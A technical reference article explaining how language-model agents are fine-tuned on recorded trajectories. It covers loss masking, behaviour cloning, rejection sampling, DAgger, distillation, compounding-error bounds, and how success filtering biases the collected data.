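# Fine-tuning agents on trajectories collected once or in rounds: distribution shift and its remedies

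## How agents are fine-tuned on recorded trajectories

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a terminal command, clicking a link or querying a search engine, and reading the results. Language models first learn to continue text. Developers who want one to act well over dozens of steps usually fine-tune it on records of such work. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower body of data. A trajectory is the turn-by-turn record of one attempt at a task.

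Developers often collect all their trajectories before training starts. They can also collect some, train the agent, and then use the trained agent to collect more. The choice matters because an agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, so training changes those situations as well as the agent's behaviour.

### The loop and its terms

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the loop in a form that fits most of this work. A task arrives as a prompt $x$, for example a bug report. At turn $t$ the model produces an action $a_t$, which may contain written reasoning as well as a tool call. The environment (a code repository, a website, a simulated kitchen) executes the action and returns an observation $o_t$. The next action then depends on everything so far:

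$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen. For these agents, the policy is the language model itself. The state $s_t$ is everything the policy conditions on at turn $t$, normally the whole history. It excludes facts about the environment that the agent has not yet observed, such as a bug in a file it never opened. Some set-ups trim the history. In *State2State* (2026), for example, the model receives the task, the current observation, recent history and a list of permitted actions. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, counts every prefix of the generated text as a state, but the turn is a more convenient unit for agents.

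The loop ends when the agent issues a finishing action or runs out of turns. Producing one such trajectory is called a rollout. A check, such as a suite of unit tests, then usually marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

The teacher is a stronger policy that provides behaviour to imitate, the student is the policy in training, and the base policy is the model before the fine-tuning in question. On-policy data come from states that the current student reaches, while off-policy data come from states that any other policy reached, including an older version of the student. A trajectory that was on-policy when the student produced it becomes off-policy once training has changed the student.

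### Benchmarks, and how to read their scores

Five environments come up repeatedly:

- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real GitHub issues with problem statements that people have checked. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests decide whether it has resolved the issue.
- SWE-Gym: 2,438 similar tasks from 11 other Python repositories, each with a working environment and tests, which Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built for training.
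- WebArena: working copies of sites such as an online shop and a forum, where the agent carries out a user's request in a browser.
- ALFWorld: a household simulation in text, where the agent issues commands to find, clean or move objects.
- HotpotQA: questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, which agents usually answer with a search tool.

The scores in later sections come from small open models, typically with a few billion to 32 billion parameters. They are useful for comparing training methods on the same model but are weak evidence of what the best agents can do. Li and colleagues' best 4-billion-parameter student resolves 27.3% of SWE-bench Verified. In early 2025, *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3%, and frontier agents have improved well beyond that since.

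### What the loss covers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories raises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded actions. Write the whole trajectory as a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and give each token a mask $m_j$, which is 1 if the policy produced the token and 0 otherwise. The loss for one trajectory is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{j} m_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j})}{\sum_j m_j}$$

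where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A recorded token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest where the model found the recorded action surprising. *TriPhysBench* (2026) uses this form and then averages over trajectories, which gives a short trajectory as much weight as a long one. Li and colleagues write theirs as a sum over turns, so long trajectories count for more.

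In an invented repair task, a date-parsing function loses the time zone and the agent fixes it in five turns. Token counts are in brackets.

| Turn | Action (mask 1, trained on) | Observation (mask 0, context only) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Instructions and bug report (400) |
| 1 | Reasoning, then a search for `parse_date` (45) | Paths of two files that contain the name (60) |
| 2 | Command to open `dates.py` (35) | Text of the file (380) |
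| 3 | Reasoning about the lost time zone, then an edit (120) | Confirmation of the edit (25) |
| 4 | Command to run the tests (20) | Output showing that all tests pass (110) |
| 5 | Submission of the patch (15) | |

Only 235 of the 1,210 tokens enter the loss. The other 975 serve as context, as do earlier actions when the model predicts later ones. At turn 3, the student learns which edit to make given 920 tokens of recorded history, in which the right file is already open. It never trains on a history it produced itself. If the student opens the wrong file at turn 2, this trajectory contains no example of what to do next.

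Developers mask observations because a model trained on tool output learns to invent that output instead of calling the tool and reading the real answer, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). The loss keeps falling smoothly while this happens. Masking also has a drawback, because a masked observation affects learning only through the actions that follow it, mostly the next one. *ACC* (2026) points out that the model therefore gets little practice at combining evidence from distant turns.

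Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested the convention of masking observations. They fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 terminal trajectories, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens, once with the usual mask and once with the loss on observations included. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the two 4-billion versions scored about the same (4.5% against 4.4%). After identical reinforcement learning, the version that had also trained on observations scored higher (7.2% against 5.6%). At 8 billion parameters, training on observations gave slightly worse results on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better results at solving a task at least once in sixteen tries (27.0% against 23.6%). This does not really contradict the warning about invented output. Agent software normally stops the model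 at the end of its action, so a model that can predict terminal output has little chance to write any. The usual mask looks like a sensible default that nobody had tested much.

### Two kinds of single pass

Single-pass collection means gathering all the training trajectories once, with a fixed policy. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists human experts, stronger models, the agent's own exploration and groups of cooperating agents as sources of trajectories. Most single passes in this reference use either a stronger model or the agent itself, and papers often don't distinguish clearly between the two.

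R2E-Gym uses a teacher pass, in which a stronger model gathers the data and a weaker student imitates it. Jain and colleagues started from the commit histories of public Python projects and had a language model write the bug reports, as well as tests for commits that had none. After they removed every repository that overlaps with SWE-bench, 4,578 tasks remained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted these with at most 40 steps per attempt, producing 3,321 trajectories that passed the unit tests, from 2,048 of the tasks. More than half of the tasks therefore contributed no trajectories, and these were presumably the harder ones.

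Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Coder models on the teacher's reasoning and actions. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 34.4%, or to 30.4% when they left the reasoning out of the training data. They collected no further trajectories for training the agent. A gain of that size from one round of collection explains why the recipe is so common.

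In a self-collected pass, the base model attempts the tasks itself, usually many times each, with no stronger model involved. A check discards the failures, and the base model is retrained on the remaining attempts. Pan and colleagues trained students on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate experiment in the same paper, they had open models make 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks and trained them on their own successes.

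The name "rejection sampling" causes confusion because it means keeping only the trajectories that pass a check, without specifying which model produced them. *SWE-smith* (2025) uses "rejection sampling fine-tuning" for filtered trajectories from an expert model, while Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, use it for samples from a reference model such as the current one. Pan and colleagues apply it to both and add a synonym, "filtered behavior cloning". Behaviour cloning (BC) is supervised fine-tuning on complete teacher trajectories, so the synonym fits only the pass on teacher trajectories.

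The two passes can teach different things. Teacher trajectories may contain actions that the student would never have produced. A model's own successes contain only actions it already takes some of the time, and retraining makes the useful ones more frequent. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses the policy that perfect imitation of one's own successes would produce. By Bayes' rule it is

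$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy, $Q(s,a)$ its chance of eventual success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ its average chance of success from $s$. Suppose the base policy picks a good edit 20% of the time, with a 60% chance of success, and a poor edit otherwise, with a 10% chance. Its average is 20%, and the retrained policy picks the good edit 60% of the time. An action with zero probability stays at zero. Where the options differ little, almost nothing happens: in Russo's example, two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, chosen equally often, yield an overall gain from 50% to 50.005%.

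### Rounds, and the likeness to reinforcement learning

A round is one cycle of collecting trajectories with the current policy and then retraining on them. In a robotics example from *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), the robot makes 20 attempts, a filter keeps the successes, and the policy trains for 500 steps on all the successes so far and the original expert demonstrations. The updated policy then makes the next 20 attempts, and the cycle runs 20 times. Xiong and colleagues note that STaR, an early method for reasoning problems, restarts from the original pretrained model in each round, whereas their method continues from the current model.

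Self-collection resembles reinforcement learning (RL) in how it gathers and selects data. In RL, the policy acts, a reward scores the result, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The basic policy-gradient update multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the reward. If successes earn 1 and failures earn 0, the failures contribute nothing, and the update is the gradient of the supervised loss on the successes, up to a constant factor. Xiong and colleagues accordingly call rejection sampling arguably the most basic RL algorithm for language models.

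Trajectories sampled from the student match its policy exactly only for the first update after collection. After that update, the student has changed and the data are off-policy, and they are never replaced if trajectories are collected only once. Many RL methods also lower the probability of failed attempts, whereas rejection sampling discards them. Filtering a teacher's trajectories with tests also provides a reward, but that reward scores actions the student did not take, so training on them is still imitation.

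### Three choices

Nie distinguishes the source of the training states from the source of the training signal. Every method in this reference can be classified by these two choices and a third, how often trajectories are collected.

| Method | Who acts | Who supplies the right action | How often collection repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher | Teacher | Once |
| Rejection sampling, teacher pass | Teacher | Teacher, if the attempt passes the check | Once |
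| Rejection sampling, self-collected | Base policy, then the student | The same policy, if the attempt passes the check | Once or in rounds |
| DAgger | Student, often mixed with the teacher | Teacher | In rounds |
| On-policy distillation (OPD) | Student | Teacher, through its token probabilities | Continuously |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | No one; a reward scores the student's actions | Continuously |

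DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, has the teacher label the states that the student's rollouts reach, and adds the results to a growing dataset. OPD trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own rollouts. Li and colleagues show that one objective covers BC, DAgger, OPD and RL:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\, w(s,a) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big]$$

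The distribution $p_s$ depends on who acts, $p_a$ depends on whose actions serve as labels, and $w$ is a weight. In BC, the teacher determines both distributions and every weight is 1. In RL, the student determines both, and the weight measures how much better than expected an action turned out.

OPD is harder to place in the table's third column. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the labels are the student's own actions and the teacher affects only their weights, while Nie lists the teacher as the source of the signal. OPD is also hard to separate from DAgger. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that one form of distillation on the student's own text, with data accumulating over rounds, is exactly DAgger's supervised step with the teacher's full probability distribution in place of a single chosen action.

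The entries in the last column differ only in degree. In Li and colleagues' experiments, OPD ran for five rounds of 512 trajectories, with three passes over each batch, while each batch for the RL baseline had 256 trajectories, eight for each of 32 tasks. "Continuously" in that column means smaller batches and more frequent updates, and even an RL batch is slightly out of date by the time the student finishes training on it.

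## Why small errors carry an agent away from its training data

A single wrong action can lead an agent to a state that none of its training trajectories contain. Robotics researchers ran into this problem in the late 1980s, and the theory that people now apply to language-model agents grew out of their work.

### ALVINN

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, choosing a steering direction from an image of the road. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained an early version on 1,200 simulated road images. It picked nearly the right direction for about 90% of new simulated images, and it drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a human driver, but he foresaw that the network would need examples of getting back to the centre of the road after a mistake as well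 as examples of accurate driving.

A competent driver keeps to the centre of the road, so almost every recorded image shows the road from there. When a network trained on these images is driving, it sometimes drifts to one side, and the camera then shows the road from an angle missing from the training data. The network's next steering command is close to a guess, and a bad guess takes the van further from the centre.

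In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau generated the missing images in software. He shifted and rotated each camera image to produce 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres from its true position or pointed up to 6 degrees away from its true heading. A simple steering model supplied the correct direction for each. With these extra images, the network learned to follow a road from about five minutes of a person's driving, and it could then drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

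The method relied on geometry, which gives the right steering direction for a van a metre to the left without anyone having to drive there. A similar approach works for some text tasks. In *Text Editing as Imitation Game*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to turn strings such as "1 1 2" into "1 + 1 = 2" one edit at a time. They skipped edits in the correct sequence to create strings that no demonstration contained, then used an algorithm to compute the right edits from there. No such algorithm exists for a half-repaired code repository, so someone has to work out the right next action.

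Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift. The states an agent meets in use differ from those it saw in training, while the right action in each state stays the same. The environment can also cause the shift, without any error by the agent. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports that a network trained on gently curving synthetic roads became confused at a sharp bend. The problem is worse when the agent's own actions cause the shift, because each new error can take it further from its training data.

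### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result and show where it is tight. The argument needs few assumptions:

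- A task lasts $T$ turns, and each turn costs between 0 and 1. A cost of 1 could mean a turn spent off course.
- The teacher always takes the same action in a given state. (This keeps the argument simple.)
- In states from the teacher's own trajectories, the student picks a different action with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over turns. A test on held-out teacher trajectories estimates this number.
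- In all other states, the student may do anything.

Now let the teacher and the student start the same task, in an environment that responds identically to identical actions.

1. Until their first disagreement, the two produce the same history. The first disagreement therefore happens in a state that the teacher reaches, where the error rate $\epsilon$ applies.
2. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the error rate at turn $t$. The chance that the student disagrees with the teacher at some turn is at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_T = T\epsilon$.
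3. If they never disagree, they pay the same cost. If they do, the student pays at most $T$ more, which is 1 for every turn.
4. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives the bound, where $J$ is a policy's expected total cost, $\pi_e$ the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student:

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of turns on which the student can make a mistake, and the other from the number of turns that a single mistake can spoil. The bound is exact if the student makes all its mistakes on the first turn and never recovers. If the mistakes are spread evenly, a mistake at turn $t$ can spoil only the $T-t+1$ turns from $t$ onward. The total is then at most $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, which is about half the bound but still quadratic in $T$.

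### The linear bound and the cost of recovery

Ross and colleagues get a better bound by measuring the error rate in states that the student itself reaches. Let $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ be the chance that the student disagrees with the teacher in those states, and let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the task.

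The proof compares a chain of mixed policies. Policy number $t$ lets the student act for the first $t$ turns and the teacher for the rest, so policy 0 is the teacher and policy $T$ is the student. Neighbouring policies in the chain differ only in who acts at turn $t$, in a state that the student reached. Handing that one turn to the student matters only if it disagrees with the teacher, and then it adds at most $u$. Summing over all the turns gives

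$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + u\,T\,\epsilon_{\text{own}}$$

If the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few turns, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, so the bound becomes $T^2\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ and the advantage over imitation on the teacher's states disappears. Learning to correct mistakes helps an agent that has opened the wrong file, but not one that has deleted a database without a backup.

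The bound holds for any student with a low $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ but provides no method for training one. There is no particular reason to expect a low $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ from a student trained only on teacher trajectories. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, covered in a later section, as a way to train such a student.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each turn while it is on course. On held-out teacher data it would look excellent, with 98% agreement. If it never recovers, the chance that it is off course at turn $t$ is $1 - 0.98^t$, counting the turn of the mistake itself. Adding this up over all turns gives the expected number of turns off course:

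$$T - 49\,(1 - 0.98^T)$$

The table compares this agent with one that recovers from each mistake within five turns and one that recovers on the next turn.

| Turns in the task | Never recovers | Five turns per mistake (at most) | Recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 18.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 57.5 | 10 | 2 |

Going from 10 to 20 turns multiplies the first figure by 3.6, close to the factor of 4 that quadratic growth would give. Going from 50 to 100 multiplies it by only 3.1, because the agent can't be off course for more turns than there are. The bound $T^2\epsilon$ is already uninformative at 50 turns, where it equals 50, the most turns the agent could be off course.

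The "never recovers" column covers two kinds of agent. The first kind goes off course in ways the teacher could recover from, but it has never learned how. If we count every turn off course as a disagreement with the teacher, its error rate over a 50-turn task is $18.8/50$, or 38%, in its own states, compared with 2% in the teacher's states. Training on its own states could lower that rate a lot. The second kind reaches states that even the teacher couldn't recover from, so practice at recovering doesn't help, and the only remedy is to make fewer mistakes.

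### Why language-model agents are exposed twice

Later versions of ALVINN steered a van from the current image alone, so once the van was back in the middle of the road, the network was in a familiar state again. A language-model agent normally keeps its earlier actions and reasoning in its state, so a mistake changes both the environment and the text that the model reads before every later action.

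In the date-parsing task from the previous section, suppose the student edits the wrong file at turn 3, notices the mistake, and reverts the change with one command. The code is back to its original state, but the history still contains the mistaken reasoning, the bad edit and the revert. A teacher that went straight to `dates.py` never produced a history like that, so the student has to choose its next action from a state outside its training data.

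This complicates one of Ross and colleagues' reasons for expecting a small $u$, which is that after a mistake the teacher soon returns to the kind of states it would have visited anyway. An agent that keeps its full history never quite returns to them. $u$ can still be small, but only because a strong teacher works well despite some bad text in its context, which a weaker student may not do. The old text can also help, since a record of a failed edit is evidence about what not to try again. Trimming the history removes some of the bad text, but the agent also forgets what was cut.

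The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside each action, because the model writes one token at a time and reads its own tokens back. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one, which is always correct during training but in use is whatever the model produced. With a 2% training error rate and a sequence of 50 items, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 14.6 expected mistakes, compared with 1 if the model always read the correct previous item.

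### The objection from Foster, Block and Misra

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning (BC). *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the bound is much less general than people had assumed. The paper's result concerns BC with log loss, the kind of loss used in supervised fine-tuning.

The weak point of the older argument is step 2, which adds up the error rates of all the turns. Two students that both have $\epsilon = 2\%$ on 50-turn tasks get the same quadratic bound, even if their errors are distributed very differently. Student A errs independently at every turn, so it disagrees with the teacher somewhere in 64% of trajectories. Student B gets every turn wrong on one rare type of task, which makes up 2% of tasks, and copies the teacher perfectly on the rest. It disagrees in only 2% of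 trajectories and loses at most one turn per task on average.

Foster and colleagues instead work with $\rho$, the chance that the student disagrees with the teacher at least once in a trajectory. If the total reward for a task lies between 0 and $R$, the student falls short of the teacher by at most $R\rho$. Two observations then remove $T$ from the bound:

- $\rho$ has the same value whether the teacher or the student is acting, because their histories are identical up to the first disagreement. A student that rarely disagrees on the teacher's trajectories also rarely strays on its own, with no extra factor for the change of states.
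- Minimising log loss is the same as finding the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most likely. (The probability of a trajectory also depends on the environment, but that part is identical for every candidate policy.) Standard results on maximum likelihood then imply that the error falls as the number of trajectories grows, regardless of how long each one is.

For a deterministic teacher, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

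$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of teacher trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. Longer tasks give a student more chances to go wrong, but each longer trajectory also contains more evidence against a student that does. Student A would have disagreed with most of the training trajectories, so training on enough of them should reject it in favour of something better. In other words, the formula $T^2\epsilon$ is still correct, but it is wrong to hold $\epsilon$ fixed while $T$ grows.

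The next table compares the bounds, omitting constants. In it, $d$ is $\log|\Pi|$, a measure of how much there is to learn, and $u$ is the recovery cost in units of reward. All rows assume that the same weights choose the action at every turn.

| Method | One reward for pass or fail ($R=1$) | Reward at every turn ($R=T$) |
|---|---|---|
| BC, older analysis | $Td/n$ | $T^2d/n$ |
| BC with log loss, deterministic teacher | $d/n$ | $Td/n$ |
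| BC with log loss, random teacher (worst case) | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $T\sqrt{d/n}$ |
| DAgger, deterministic teacher | $uTd/n$ | $uTd/n$ |

DAgger has a better guarantee than BC only when $u$ is below 1 if rewards come at every turn, or below $1/T$ if there is a single reward at the end. Foster and colleagues also prove that a tighter analysis can't remove this limit in general. They construct problems with two states, two actions and easily recovered mistakes, on which every method falls short of the teacher by an amount of order $T/n$, even if it asks the teacher for help in the student's own states. Interaction can still do better on particular problems, but not in general without further assumptions.

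In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the student's shortfall stayed roughly flat as they lengthened a simulated walking task and an Atari game from 50 to 500 steps. It grew slightly in a car-steering game, and more clearly in the only language task, where a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute the growth to task difficulty, since longer bracket sequences need a more complex expert and $d$ therefore rises with $T$. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it makes the result less reassuring for agents. A bug that takes 100 turns to fix is usually harder than one that takes 10, so coding seems more like the bracket task than the walking task.

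Interaction does help in one problem that Foster and colleagues constructed, though they call the example somewhat contrived. The teacher's first action is very hard to imitate, but its second action easily repairs whatever went wrong in the first. DAgger solves the problem after a few attempts because it only has to learn the repair, while BC needs many trajectories to learn the first action.

### Which conditions agent fine-tuning meets

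Agent fine-tuning easily meets several of the conditions. It uses log loss, although recipes that divide each trajectory's loss by its length depart a little from the maximum-likelihood objective in the proof. A language model uses the same weights at every turn. With a separate rule for each turn, the quadratic growth would come back and DAgger would regain its advantage. A test suite that returns pass or fail caps the total reward at 1.

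The most doubtful condition is realizability, which means that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the student the same architecture as the expert. Li and colleagues trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the output of a 30-billion-parameter teacher, and many recipes have a wider gap. Training on a model's own successful trajectories comes closer to meeting the condition, since a model can represent its own behaviour, but keeping only the successes changes the behaviour it has to imitate.

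*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi et al., 2025) analyzes training without realizability, where no available model matches the teacher and some error is unavoidable. Ordinary next-token prediction amplifies that error more as sequences get longer. A more robust version limits the amplification to a factor of roughly the sequence length, and no objective of the next-token type can do better in the worst case. Methods other than supervised fine-tuning could in principle keep the factor constant. The reassuring theorem therefore applies least well to a small student of a much larger teacher, which is the most common kind of teacher pass.

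Teachers are rarely deterministic either. A language model that samples its reasoning and commands will produce different text on each attempt, which puts it in the random-teacher row of the table. Halving the shortfall can then take about four times as many trajectories, instead of twice as many with a deterministic teacher. With a single pass-or-fail reward, there is still no penalty for length.

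The theorem also assumes that the student learns from an unfiltered sample of the teacher's trajectories and is compared with the teacher on the same distribution of tasks. Rejection sampling filters that sample, so the student sees nothing of how the teacher behaves on tasks where every attempt failed. It is hard to say what $d$ should be for a network with billions of weights, and Foster and colleagues leave open which measure of complexity would fit policies in general. Their result removes task length from the formula, but a developer can't use it to determine whether 3,000 trajectories are enough.

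### Counting labels instead of trajectories

Another reply keeps the assumptions of realizability and a deterministic teacher but measures the teacher's work differently. Foster and colleagues count whole trajectories, so labelling one state counts as much as labelling every state in the trajectory. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the labelled states. Their variant of DAgger runs the current student, picks one random state from the rollout, asks the teacher for the right action there and updates the student before the next rollout. With $N$ labels its shortfall is of order $uTd/N$. BC with the same number of labelled states has only $N/T$ trajectories, so its shortfall is of order $RTd/N$.

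If a label in one of the student's states costs $C$ times as much as a state in an ordinary teacher trajectory, the interactive method has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$. Suppose a task has 50 turns with a reward at each, and a mistake loses at most 5 turns' reward. Interactive labels are then worth buying at up to roughly ten times the price. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ equals $R$ and interactive labels offer no advantage at any price, as in Ross and colleagues' bound.

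Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robot-control tasks of 1,000 steps each. On several of them, the interactive method matched or beat behavior cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Their result gives no direct evidence about language models, whose teachers must read a long history before they can label anything.

Theorists have largely accepted Foster and colleagues' finding. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), on imitation with several interacting agents, calls it surprising and reports that, in the single-agent case, being able to question the expert brings no general advantage, while access to the environment does. Researchers working on language-model agents have been slower to take the finding into account. Li and colleagues, for example, still motivate their method with the quadratic worst case and leave out the conditions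 under which a student avoids it.

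## How one round of collection narrows behaviour and leads to overfitting

Most single rounds of collection keep only successful trajectories, so Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning doesn't cover them. A student trained on the few thousand trajectories that remain, often several per task, can end up handling fewer kinds of task than the policy that produced them, or having fewer ways to solve each one. It can also overfit by learning details of the training tasks that don't help on other tasks. Four mechanisms produce these effects, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

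### Success filters favour easy tasks

Suppose a policy attempts three tasks equally often and solves them 90%, 50% and 5% of the time. Keeping only the successes gives task $i$ an expected share of $p_i / \sum_j p_j$ of the training data, where $p_i$ is its solve rate.

| Solve rate | Share of attempts | Share of kept successes | Chance that four attempts yield no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 62% | 0.01% |
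| 50% | 33% | 34% | 6% |
| 5% | 33% | 3% | 81% |

About one in thirty kept trajectories comes from the task on which the agent has most to learn, and four attempts at that task usually produce none. A developer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Real collections look similar. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attempt each of 300 GitHub issues five times. It solved 37 issues every time, 51 some of the time and 212 never. The 37 issues it always solved make up 12% of the total but account for 185 of the 292 successful trajectories, or 63%. Keeping only successful trajectories would have removed 71% of the issues from the data.

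In *AGENTBANK*, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) called this difficulty bias and tried to measure it. At the time, most agent training data came from GPT-4. One such dataset, AgentInstruct, was built by discarding more than 90% of the collected trajectories as failures. Song and colleagues used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a request. They took 300 training tasks from AgentInstruct and 300 from their own dataset, which relied less on filtering, and held back another 50 from each.

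Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 17.8 on AgentInstruct's training tasks and 15.8 on WebShop's official test set, so the training tasks were somewhat easier than the test. On the less filtered set's training tasks it scored 16.2, against 16.0 on the test set. This bias toward easier tasks made almost no difference on this benchmark. The student trained on AgentInstruct scored 62.4 on the official test, and the student trained on the less filtered set scored 62.8. WebShop tasks resemble each other quite closely, so the bias could well matter more where hard tasks need skills that easy ones don't.

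To keep the hard tasks in the dataset, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own failed attempt along with the correct answer, asked it to try again, and ran the new actions to check them. Human annotators compared 100 of these database-query trajectories with ordinary ones and rated 73 pairs as equally good. Annotators can still overlook a subtler problem, because an agent that already knows the answer has no reason to look for the evidence that the student will have to find.

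Li, Yu and colleagues found signs of this when they let the collecting agent read a summary of earlier attempts at the same issue. They trained one student on those trajectories and another on ordinary ones. The first scored 1.33 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine languages other than Python, and 2.78 points lower on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 longer tasks.

### A small sample loses valid routes

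If an agent has two equally good ways to fix a bug, it might change the parser 60% of the time and convert the input first 40% of the time. In five successful samples, there is a 7.8% chance ($0.6^5$) that all of them change the parser and a 1.0% chance that all of them convert the input. Rarer routes are much more likely to be lost. A route that the agent takes 10% of the time has a 59% chance of being absent from five samples, and it takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

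Variety falls on average even when both routes survive. Let $q$ be the share of one route, so that two independent attempts take different routes with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is 48% here. If the student copies the proportions $\hat q$ in a sample of $n$ trajectories, the expected probability becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2\hat q(1-\hat q)\big] = 2q(1-q)\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With five samples, it drops from 48% to 38.4%. Each route's average share across many such sets of five doesn't change, but any single set tends to be lopsided.

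This arithmetic treats each task separately, so it probably overstates the loss. Because a student uses the same weights for every task, it may still learn a route missing from one task's trajectories if the route appears in another's. Fine-tuning also lowers the probability of an unseen route without setting it to zero. An agent that gets a single attempt may do just as well after forgetting one of two equally good routes. It does worse when the route it remembers isn't available, for instance because the parser belongs to an outside library that it can't edit.

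Collecting more samples from the same policy helps less and less. In Li, Yu and colleagues' data, one attempt per issue solves 58.4 of the 300 issues on average. The second attempt adds 13.1, and the third, fourth and fifth add 8.0, 5.1 and 3.4. The attempts also edit mostly the same files. On the issues GLM-5.1 never solved, the files edited in any two failed attempts had an average overlap of 0.84, where 1 means identical sets. Successful attempts could overlap because a bug has one right place to fix, but that explanation fits failed attempts less well, since the agent kept returning to files that hadn't worked.

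These figures describe the collected data, but they don't show whether the student varies less after training. The closest evidence comes from *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on two existing sets of trajectories, Agent-FLAN and AgentGym, and on its own set. Across five text-based environments, taking the best of ten random attempts per task instead of one deterministic attempt raised success by about 25 points on average for the AgentGym and AgentRefine students, but by less than 15 for the Agent-FLAN student. The smaller gain would fit a student that keeps trying much the same thing. However, the paper did not run the ten-attempt test on the model before fine-tuning, so the result can't show that training reduced the variety.

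### Repetition teaches the task

Trajectories from one task repeat the same file names, bug and fix. A student can lower its training loss either by memorising these details or by learning how to find such bugs. Extra epochs (passes over the whole dataset) add to the repetition. If a developer makes 30 attempts at each task and trains on the successful ones for three epochs, a task with a 90% solve rate supplies about 27 near-copies of one fix, so the student trains on that fix about 81 times. A task with a 5% solve rate supplies one or two successes, which the student trains on about five times in total.

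*SWE-smith* reports that tasks the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse, as Pan and colleagues had also found. Its developers therefore kept at most three trajectories per task, which, with some other minor filtering, cut their data from 6,457 trajectories to 5,016. The main account gives no figure for the harm, so this is more a practitioners' observation than a measured effect.

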